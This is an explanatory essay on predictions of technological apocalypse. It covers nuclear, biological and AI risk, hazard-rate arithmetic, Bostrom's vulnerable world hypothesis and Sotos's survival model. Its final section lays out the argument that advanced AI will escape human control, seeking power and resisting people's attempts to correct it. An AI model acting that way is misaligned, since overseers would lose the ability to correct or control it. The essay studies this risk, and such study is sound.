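# Predictions of technological apocalypse within decades: the arguments and the record

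## What a prediction of technological apocalypse claims

A technological apocalypse is a disaster in which technology drives humanity extinct or causes a lasting collapse of civilization. Predictions of one were rare until about a century ago and have been common since. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, traces the first speculation that humans might wipe themselves out to the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky, who in 1844 imagined humanity blowing itself up after running out of resources. The public took up the idea only after the First World War. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a sceptical history of such predictions published in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor (2026) finds that people between the wars mostly feared some unknown future weapon at some unknown date. After 1945 more people feared a particular technology and expected it to destroy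 civilization within their lifetimes. Predictions have focused in turn on nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming, and in 2026 they are mainly about artificial intelligence (AI).

Extinction means that no human being is left alive. Collapse is harder to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes it as a large and persistent loss of the organization, technology and institutions that sustain the present global civilization. The paper calls a collapse irreversible if the survivors have permanently lost the means to rebuild, though rebuilding need not restore today's states or machines. Similarly, the wiki of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is global and irreversible. It calls a global collapse from which people can recover only a "global catastrophe".

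There is a reason to prefer "lasting" to the slightly stronger "irreversible". The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that someone living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain it was permanent. The same is true of a civilization's collapse. If it had continued for many generations with no sign of recovery, it would count as lasting, even though nobody could prove it would never end.

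Some definitions are narrower. In a 2022 law, the US Congress limited "existential risk" to outcomes that end in human extinction, and used "global catastrophic risk" for events that would seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide (quoted in Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). Greaves thinks a definition limited to extinction is too narrow for most purposes. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning, which she considers similarly bad.

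Religious prophecies of the end of the world are far older than technological predictions, though Landau-Taylor thinks both affect believers in much the same way. The Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment were waiting for Christ, not technology, to turn society into a permanent utopia. In the older traditions the end also has a meaning, and whatever is valuable survives in an afterlife or a rebirth of the world. In a blog post on the same history, Moynihan wrote that apocalypse "secures a sense of an ending" while extinction means "the ending of sense". Some AI predictions are slightly closer to religious prophecy because they present a permanent utopia as the alternative to extinction. But a technological prediction describes physical causes, so other people can check the steps and try to interrupt them.

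Worry about jobs or culture is also different from a prediction of technological apocalypse. Losing one's work or independence to machines can be a serious harm, but it leaves a living society that can respond. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) describes both kinds of fear in the 1920s. Some people dreaded automated labour, while Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) had robots exterminate mankind. Only the extermination would qualify as a technological apocalypse. The novelist R. Austin Freeman argued in 1921 that reliance on machines was degrading the human species and might even annihilate it. His view falls somewhere in between, since degradation alone would not qualify.

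### Three test cases

The Second World War killed more people than any other war, but it was not a technological apocalypse. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, it killed about seven percent of Europe's population, and close to forty percent in the worst-hit regions. Those shares are roughly the same as in the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took about a decade to grow past their prewar populations.

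A nuclear war that killed a hundred million people would kill a little more than one percent of the people now alive. Landau-Taylor expects that the survivors would rebuild and that the war would be remembered as one more devastating war, though he grants that the thought seems "even morally offensive". If they did rebuild, the war would not meet the definition of an apocalypse, and neither would a disaster that killed billions if people recovered from it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that two catastrophes with comparable losses can lead to very different futures, depending on whether the survivors keep the knowledge and coordination they need to rebuild. If the survivors' descendants never got beyond subsistence, as in Greaves's example, a war with the same death toll would be an apocalypse.

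A permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies is harder to classify. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that it could happen in small steps, without any single transformative advance in AI. As AI systems replaced human thinking and labour in one field after another, people would lose their means of steering the economy and the state. Some of that influence is deliberate, and some exists only because institutions have always needed people to run them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts them with the conventional one, in which AI systems seize control rapidly.

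This outcome is not a technological apocalypse by the definition above, since people are alive and civilization is running, but many writers would object. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) groups a civilization that is intact "but locked into a terrible form" with extinction and unrecoverable collapse, because each destroys humanity's potential. By contrast, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, equate the most severe degree of lost control with human extinction and leave disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. They also found that experts disagree about whether "loss of control" has to be permanent.

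The case for keeping the loss of "meaningful influence" separate is practical. Observers can see whether everyone is dead or whether industry and government have gone, but whether people have lost meaningful influence depends partly on a moral judgement about which kinds of influence matter, as Sienicki and Sienicki concede. A historian would also struggle to say in which decade the loss had happened. Keeping it separate does not imply that it is a lesser evil. If a forecaster expects AI systems to take control and extinction to follow, the loss of control is the mechanism of an apocalypse in the full sense.

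### The four parts of a prediction

A complete prediction has a mechanism (what the technology does and how the harm spreads), a severity, a date, and a reason why nobody will stop it. Evidence for one part does little to support the others. Someone who shows that an AI system could cause serious harm, for instance, still has to explain how the harm would spread across the world, why intervention would fail, and why the survivors could not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on a separate argument for each of these steps.

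Winston Churchill's essay *Shall We All Commit Suicide?*, published in Nash's Pall Mall Magazine in 1924, contains every part of such a prediction except a date. Officials of the League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War to keep the peace, reissued it as a pamphlet in the United States. More than 250,000 copies were distributed within two weeks, according to Freeman's *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question* (2010).

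The essay runs to under 3,000 words in the transcription by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2023). Churchill asked whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day have the force of a thousand tons of cordite, an explosive, and whether radio could steer pilotless aircraft full of explosives onto cities. He also named poison gas, and plague, anthrax and crop blight that armies would spread deliberately. He was inconsistent about how severe the catastrophe would be. He wrote that mankind could now "unfailingly accomplish its own extermination", but elsewhere he described the ruin of the world and a vast fall in population, or one side enslaving the other. His only indication of timing was the phrase "still distant tempest". He doubted that anyone would stop it, because hatred in Europe was as strong as ever and the League, which the United States had deserted, was too weak to restrain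 it. He expected nations that thought their survival was at stake to use any means they had.

Much of the mechanism Churchill described existed within 21 years. Germany launched pilotless flying bombs at London in 1944, and in 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a single bomb, much larger and more powerful than the orange-sized one he had imagined. He was also right that the League might fail to prevent another war, but wrong that desperate nations would use every weapon they had. Less than a year after the essay appeared, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned chemical and biological weapons in war. Harper notes that no army used chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War. Germany did not use them there even as it faced total defeat. Whatever the reason for that restraint, Churchill had not allowed for it. He was also wrong about the severity,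 at least for that war. But because he gave no date, a defender can still reply that the war he had in mind is yet to come.

### Flat predictions, warnings and probabilities

Churchill gave a conditional warning that a general doom might follow unless nations strengthened the League, and he wrote to persuade them to do so. Such a warning is hard to judge when people heed it, because their response may have prevented the disaster. In this case nations did not strengthen the League, and civilization survived the war that followed. That outcome counts against the warning in a way that a peaceful 1940s would not have.

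A flat prediction is a claim that a catastrophe will happen, with no condition that would prevent it. The British politician Stanley Baldwin made one in 1932, when he told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. That civilization's survival of the Second World War was enough to refute him.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe now often state a probability. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two such forecasts from 2026. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten percent, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave maybe 20 percent to AI making normal life impossible within a year. Neither forecast will be refuted if its deadline passes without catastrophe, since both left room for survival. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether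 the things someone rates at ten percent happen about one time in ten. The two figures are also not comparable, because Shlegeris was counting collateral damage such as a major war, from which people might recover. Part of his 20 percent therefore falls well short of a technological apocalypse.

### Possible, eventual and soon

Someone who warns that a technology could destroy civilization may mean that the catastrophe is possible in principle, that it will come eventually, or that it will come within decades. These claims need different evidence, but people often confuse them.

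The easiest claim to establish is that a technological apocalypse is possible. Landau-Taylor, who is sceptical of these predictions, grants that radioactive cobalt dust would kill everyone outside shelters if somebody could spread it over the whole Earth, and that some degree of global warming would drive humans extinct. He objects that popular predictions go straight from the possibility of catastrophe to the claim that it will happen soon.

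A catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year can become likely over a long period. The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. The cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once over a span of years. A hazard rate of one in a thousand gives a cumulative risk of a little under ten percent over a century and makes the catastrophe almost certain over several thousand years. According to Moynihan, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1796 that the chance of a comet striking the Earth was low but would accumulate over long periods.

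If people learn to control the technology and the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough, the catastrophe may never come. A claim that it will come "eventually" is therefore partly a claim about how people will behave for a very long time.

A catastrophe within decades is likely only if the hazard rate is high now or will soon become high. Growth in destructive power does not by itself establish either. Landau-Taylor accepts that humanity is closer to being able to destroy itself than it was in 1918, but says this does not settle whether to fear the end in five years or in five hundred. If a deadline passes and civilization survives, the forecaster was wrong about the timing, but the catastrophe may be as possible as before.

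One way to estimate a hazard rate is to use a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. For technological apocalypse the base rate is zero, which is some reassurance about technologies that have existed for a long time but much less about a new one. For most questions the forecaster also has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, and this choice can decide the answer. The great powers fought each other repeatedly before 1945, which makes a nuclear war between them look likely. But nuclear-armed countries have never used nuclear weapons against each other, even when they fought, as India and Pakistan did in 1999, and that makes it look unlikely. With AI, a sceptic will point to earlier predictions of doom, none of which came true. Someone who fears AI can answer that this is the wrong reference class, because no earlier technology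 could make plans and carry them out.

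## The argument that destructive power grows and spreads

The most general argument for expecting a technological apocalypse does not depend on any one technology. It has five premises:

1. The greatest harm that technology allows people to do keeps growing.
2. The means of doing it reach more and more people.
3. Some of those people will use the means, on purpose or by mistake.
4. Defence and control do not keep pace.
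5. Even a small yearly risk adds up over time.

Someone who accepts all five premises has reason to expect a catastrophe eventually, whatever weapon or accident causes it. To show that it will come within decades, a forecaster also has to put numbers on the premises, and good numbers are hard to find.

### Growing power on a finite Earth

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early version of this argument in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), an essay for Fortune magazine. He sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, and a computer he created had played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb. He thought the danger came from the Earth's limited size. Since the eighteenth century, better energy supplies, controls and communications had let people run larger operations over larger areas, and this expansion had relieved the tensions that new technology created. By 1955 the effects of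 some technologies were approaching the scale of the whole planet, so the room to expand was running out.

The problem first appeared in war. He thought that by 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to suffer a major defeat without collapsing. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. An attacker might win with a minor invention before the defender could devise a countermeasure.

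Von Neumann did not blame any particular invention. He thought useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that nobody could ban one and keep the other. Governments that tried to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps five years. A lasting ban would need a world authority so powerful that it could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and he could recommend only a long series of small, correct decisions.

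He thought the crisis would probably go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, but that it would be presumptuous to say whether war would come by then. He more confidently expected people to intervene in the climate on a huge scale within a few decades, and he feared new forms of climatic warfare. Neither has happened, although he also noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world.

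The dangerous actors in that essay are states. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that individuals could become dangerous too. His Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) compares the weapons of the twentieth century with three newer technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to need no rare materials or large facilities. He called the threat "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" because knowledge alone would be enough.

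Joy illustrated this with Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose home-made bombs killed three people in 17 years. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist", he wrote. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a self-replicating machine could make copies of itself, so the amount of harm would not depend on how much material the attacker had.

Joy also pointed out that companies were developing these technologies for profit, while governments had developed nuclear weapons in secret laboratories. That made it harder to separate dangerous work from useful work, as von Neumann had argued 45 years earlier. But Joy drew the opposite conclusion from von Neumann, that people should give up certain kinds of research altogether, a policy he called relinquishment. His model was the US decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by an international convention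 against them in 1972.

The convention was an awkward model, since the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, also objected, asking whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling their treatments because somebody might misuse the technology.

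### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn instead of listing particular technologies. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

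Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

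Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason. Scientists in other countries would have found the method for themselves. Once the method was public, governments could have confiscated batteries and window panes, but broken glass would have remained available for a long time.

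Some of the people who gained the ability to destroy a city would have used it, out of hatred, for ransom, because of a delusion, or out of curiosity. In the optimistic version of the story, the survivors abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even then, the knowledge might survive, and the next civilization that learned to make glass could build the weapons again.

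Szilard could not have known in advance how hard a bomb would be to build, so the example shows that a black ball is conceivable, though not that the urn contains one. Bostrom treats that as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there is none.

Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Under that condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out attacks, and no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

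Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. Fifteen percent is now more than 1.2 billion people, but the survivors might rebuild, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technological apocalypse ever happened. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, about extinction and permanent ruin, but leaves it aside.

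Nick Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could devastate the world. Only one, which he calls "easy nukes", requires the technology to spread widely. In that case, so many people can cause mass destruction that some of them will. How easy an attack must be depends on how much harm it does. If a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb after a year's work, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions, one success would be enough to devastate the world, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

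In "safe first strike", only a few governments have the weapons, but each has a strong reason to attack first. During the Cold War, missile submarines reduced that temptation because an attacker could not destroy them all at once. If they had been easy to track, a crisis might have led either side to attack first out of fear. In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive than it really is, and the damage comes from vast numbers of people doing something profitable and slightly harmful, such as burning fuel, rather than from an attack.

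The remaining possibility is a mistake. Before the US hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of six megatons, with a range of four to eight. The bomb yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Before the first atomic explosion nine years earlier, scientists at the same laboratory had calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the 1954 calculation and not the earlier one.

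Someone could reject the claim that destructive technology is spreading to individuals and still fear war, pollution or accidents. Reasoning about large numbers of people with varied motives gives much less support to predictions of those three dangers, so the forecaster needs separate evidence about governments, markets or physics.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

The last premise follows from arithmetic. If the hazard rate is *h*, the chance of getting through one year without the catastrophe is 1 − *h*. If the rate stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, so the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. At one percent a year, the cumulative risk is about 22 percent over 25 years and 39 percent over 50.

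| Hazard rate | Risk over 25 years | Risk over 50 years | Risk over 100 years | Years until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 1% a year | 22% | 39% | 63% | 69 |
| 10% a year | 93% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 7 |

If the risk of destruction were 0.1 percent a year, the five premises could all be true and civilization would still have a 95 percent chance of surviving the next half-century.

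Forecasters do not know the true rate, and averaging their guesses before using the formula exaggerates the long-run risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. The average rate is one percent, which would give a 63 percent risk over a century. But the risk is about 10 percent in the first case and 85 percent in the second, and the average risk is only 47 percent. The longer civilization survives, the more reason the forecaster has to think the lower rate is right.

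John Sotos, a physician, built a model that derives the hazard rate from the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to know how long civilizations remain able to communicate between the stars, and he counted the loss of that ability as the end. His model has two inputs. *E* is the number of actors who have the means to end civilization, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The actors decide independently, and the first one to act ends civilization. The chance that civilization survives for *y* years is then:

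(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

The median survival time, after which there is an even chance that civilization has ended, is roughly 0.7 divided by *E* × *P*, where *E* is the number of actors able to cause the catastrophe and *P* is the chance that each does so in a given year. Suppose there are 10,000 actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year. Nearly all of them would never cause the catastrophe in their lifetimes, but their combined hazard rate would be about one percent a year, which gives a median survival time of about 69 years.

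Changing either input by a factor of ten changes the answer by the same factor. Here are the median survival times, in years, for nearby values:

| Number of actors | One in 10 million a year each | One in a million a year each | One in 100,000 a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,930 | 693 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 693 | 69 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 69 | 7 | 0.7 |

The median ranges from several thousand years to a few months, and nobody has measured either input to within a factor of ten.

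Sotos put *E* at about two for the technology of his time, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how high it might go, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. About 1.56 million author names appeared on them, and about 180,000 of those were on five or more articles. Sotos argued that if somebody discovered a sufficiently dangerous technique, many people would already have the background to use it. He did not claim that the people he counted could end civilization with existing techniques.

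With 180,000 capable actors, the median would be less than four years if each had a one-in-a-million chance (*P*), and almost 4,000 years if the chance were one in a billion. Sotos had data relevant to the number of actors but none for *P*, which covers everything from hatred and mental illness to clumsiness.

Some of his simplifications make the model too optimistic. If the number of capable actors grew by two percent a year, the median of 69 years would fall to about 43. The model also assigns everyone the same small *P*, so it leaves out anyone who acquires the skill specifically to end civilization, and one such person would be enough.

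Another simplification, that the weapon always works, is pessimistic. In practice, *P* is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, and an attempt can fail at many points. If one capable actor in 10,000 tried each year and one attempt in 100 succeeded, *P* would be one in a million. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the median would rise from 69 years to almost 7,000, so the record of actual attackers matters a great deal.

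### Has destructive power grown and spread?

The largest human-made explosion was a Soviet hydrogen bomb test of about 50 megatons in 1961. By Bostrom's figures, the world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. There are now roughly 12,000. By those measures, destructive power grew enormously for four decades and then shrank. The first premise could still be true, because governments chose to stop expanding their arsenals and could expand them again. But the decline shows that people can build fewer weapons even as technology allows them to build more.

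Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly than von Neumann feared. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had them, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and partly to the difficulty of making fissile material.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post responding to Bostrom, he lists the means people worry about, including guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computer hacking. He has yet to see a data series showing that individuals and small groups can do more and more harm with any of them.

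The record since 2000 partly supports the objection. Joy wrote that year that extreme individuals were about to become terrifyingly powerful. The deadliest attack by a non-state group since then was on September 11, 2001, when hijackers using knives and airliners killed almost 3,000 people. No individual has used advanced technology to do comparable harm.

But the missing trend Hanson points to counts more against a steady slide towards disaster than against a sudden jump, because casualty figures would not show a rare attack with a new technology until it happened. In Bostrom's alternative history, deaths from home-made nuclear bombs would have stayed at zero until someone worked out how to make one using glass.

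The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo is a harder case for believers in the argument. In the early 1990s it had a fortune, thousands of followers and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on a vast scale. It tried repeatedly to make biological weapons. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they used a harmless strain and caused no known cases of the disease. Their efforts with botulinum toxin also failed. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin, and in March 1995 it released some on the Tokyo subway, killing fewer than fifteen people and injuring thousands.

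Aum's failures suggest that money, scientists and murderous intent are not enough. Laboratory work depends on practical skill that people learn by watching others and making mistakes, and published instructions tend to leave much of it out. A secretive group has trouble acquiring that skill because it cannot openly hire experienced people, ask outsiders for help or test its weapons, and its members may be afraid to tell the leader about failures. The need for practical skill is also a reason to doubt that counting scientific authors is a good way to estimate Sotos's *E*, since someone who has worked on one part of a problem may not be able to do all of it. Sotos counted only actors who could both obtain a weapon and deliver it effectively.

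Aum's failure does not show that other groups would fail. If each well-funded attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, the first would still probably fail. Aum was also limited to the biology of the early 1990s. Bostrom treats the episode as evidence about motives, because both Aum and al-Qaeda sought biological and nuclear weapons and would probably have used them.

### AI as an aid to attackers

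The need for practical skill is a strong barrier only as long as that skill is hard to acquire. An AI system that answered questions the way an experienced colleague does could weaken that barrier. In Sotos's model, people using such a system would increase the number of capable actors, and each attempt might also become more likely to succeed. An AI system that acted against human wishes would itself be an additional actor, and Sotos allowed for counting machines in *E*.

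According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution, since the tests had not established that the models would provide such help. A model that answers written questions well may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

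A randomized trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that directly. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

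The models of mid-2025, then, mostly failed to make up for novices' lack of practical skill. But even a modest benefit could matter if it applied at every stage of a long project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five independent steps, it would make completing all five about five times as likely. The trial also provides little evidence about the much more capable models released since, or about how much AI helps trained people, who may be the greater worry because they already have the skills the novices lacked.

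### Would anyone use it?

Very few people want to kill everyone. Most terrorists have political aims that require survivors, and a disease that spread freely would kill their supporters too. But in a large enough population there will be exceptions, as Aum showed. A few are enough for the argument to hold if the weapon is powerful and easy to make. If it is hard to make, they also have to be competent and patient, and far fewer people combine those qualities with a wish to end the world.

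Someone who doesn't want a catastrophe can also start one. Ord opens *The Precipice* with an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, a US warship dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine had been out of radio contact for days. It was extremely hot inside, and crew members were fainting from carbon dioxide. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo.

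The political officer agreed, and on the three other submarines in the group, his and the captain's consent would have been enough to fire. But B-59 happened to be carrying the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and calmed the captain down. Nobody knows whether the captain, Savitsky, would have fired. Ord thinks a nuclear strike on the US fleet would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war.

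The incident is good evidence that a government's control over its weapons can fail under stress. It is weaker evidence for a high hazard rate, because a forecaster can count it either as a near-disaster or as a case in which requiring several people to agree prevented one. To turn such incidents into a yearly probability, the forecaster has to guess how often they would have ended differently, which can't be counted from the historical record.

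### Does defence keep pace?

Joy thought that defences against the new technologies would come too late, and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. An automatic defence against self-replicating machines, for example, might attack the living world it was supposed to protect, much as an immune system can attack the body.

Sotos has more practical reasons for expecting defence to lag. After an attack with a new disease, somebody has to detect it, identify the cause, develop a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and get them to people before the disease takes hold. Governments also have to decide in time to use the remedy. If attackers can keep finding new methods, defenders might counter each one and still always face another. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, he calculates, civilization could be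 exposed for a million years.

The history of medicine supports both sides. Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980, after the disease had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. In 2020 researchers developed effective vaccines against COVID-19 in less than a year, much faster than for any earlier disease. But the virus had spread around the world well before then and had killed more than a million people, and a deadlier disease would have left less time to respond.

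Some defences, such as clean indoor air, good masks and sensors that detect unfamiliar diseases, would help against many diseases at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Sotos's calculation about a million attacks assumes that each needs its own remedy, so general defences would weaken it. His model does allow for them, because *E* counts only actors whose attack would get past the existing defences. He describes better defence as a straightforward, though challenging, way to make *E* much smaller.

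Direct defence against nuclear weapons has failed, as von Neumann expected, because no country can stop a large missile attack. If anything has kept the peace, it is the threat of retaliation, which technology helped sustain by providing submarines that could survive a first strike. Von Neumann saw little chance that the two superpowers could hold each other in check, but so far they have. The threat of retaliation works on a few governments with a great deal to lose, but it would not deter a cult that welcomes the end of the world.

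Bostrom thinks governments would need extremely effective policing, including constant surveillance of everyone, to control individuals in a world with a black ball. Preventing governments from causing devastation would take much stronger global governance. Either power could be dangerous in itself, since a regime that could see everything might become impossible to remove. He does not claim to have settled whether the protection would justify these dangers. Less drastic measures are available for some technologies. He suggests, for example, that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that private buyers would not need their own machines.

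### A time of perils

If power keeps growing and spreading, the hazard rate should keep rising, but some of the most worried people expect it to rise and then fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested in 1994 that civilizations on many planets might go through a "time of perils" soon after discovering science. Some would learn to limit what people may do and come through safely, and others would perish. Joy and Ord both quote the passage.

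In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord explained why he thinks such a period has begun. For most of its 200,000 years, humanity faced only natural risks such as asteroids. With the atomic bomb, the risks people posed to themselves exceeded the natural risks for the first time. He calls the period since then the precipice. In his book he adds that humanity's power has grown rapidly while its wisdom has grown haltingly, if at all, and that newer technologies such as engineered disease and AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

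Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and he attributes well over half of that risk to misaligned AI. Since his definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent dystopias, his figure for a technological apocalypse would be somewhat lower. Spread evenly over the century, one in six is about 0.18 percent a year.

At that rate, humanity would have a 40 percent chance of surviving five centuries and a 16 percent chance of surviving ten. Ord therefore calls the situation unsustainable. He expects that in the next few centuries people will either act decisively to protect themselves or probably lose their future.

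A falling hazard rate can keep the total risk well below certainty. If the rate starts at one percent a year and people cut it by a twentieth each year, the total risk levels off at about 18 percent, however long civilization lasts. At a constant one percent a year, the total risk would reach 87 percent after two centuries and keep rising. The two cases differ little in the first decade.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk of extinction will fall. His paper *High risk, low reward* (2023) mainly examines the claim that reducing this risk now is astronomically important because so many future lives depend on it. People who make this claim often also believe that the risk is very high, and Thorstad shows that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile.

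In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk. If the risk is 20 percent a century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century, because humanity will probably not last long. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the expected future is worth almost a thousand times as much as one century. Preventing a catastrophe in a high-risk world therefore saves a rather short future, because another catastrophe is likely to follow.

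A time of perils would restore the high expected value of the future only if the danger ended soon and the risk afterwards were very low. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century from then on, the expected value in Thorstad's model rises to about 640 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value falls back to about four, because humanity would almost certainly not reach the safe period.

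Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall sharply. According to a short *Summary* of his paper, he examines three arguments that it will and finds none of them convincing. One is Ord's idea that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, which Thorstad thinks nobody has stated precisely. Its supporters would have to explain why people who are still inventing more dangerous things will become so much better at handling them that the risk drops by a factor of a hundred or more.

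Settling other planets might also reduce the risk, since one attack would be less likely to reach everyone. Joy asked whether people would take their problems with them. Sotos would count each planet as a separate civilization with its own hazard rate, which makes the survival of at least one more likely. But he expects any civilization to master biotechnology well before it can settle other worlds, so the danger would begin before settlement could reduce it.

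None of this shows that the present risk is low. In that paper, Thorstad accepts a high figure for the sake of argument and asks what follows from it. If he is right that no safe period is coming, anyone who believes the risk is 20 percent each century should expect humanity to last only a few more centuries. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to reconsider the 20 percent estimate.

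## The argument that advanced AI will escape human control

Ord attributes most of his one-in-six estimate to misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The usual argument for expecting such systems to cause a catastrophe has seven premises:

1. Companies or governments will build AI systems far more able than people at the work that brings power, such as science, strategy and hacking.
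2. Those systems will pursue goals, making plans and carrying them out.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intended.
4. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals will tend to seek it.
5. Such a system could win a struggle against people.
6. Competition will lead firms to build and use these systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.
7. People could not regain control afterwards.

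When such AI might arrive is a separate dispute. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) explains why losing control of it would be worse than an ordinary malfunction. A capable system with the wrong goals might try to stop people from fixing the problem, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

People who make the argument often compare humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

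### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents the most uncompromising recent version of the argument. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI that greatly exceeds human ability, literally everyone will die.

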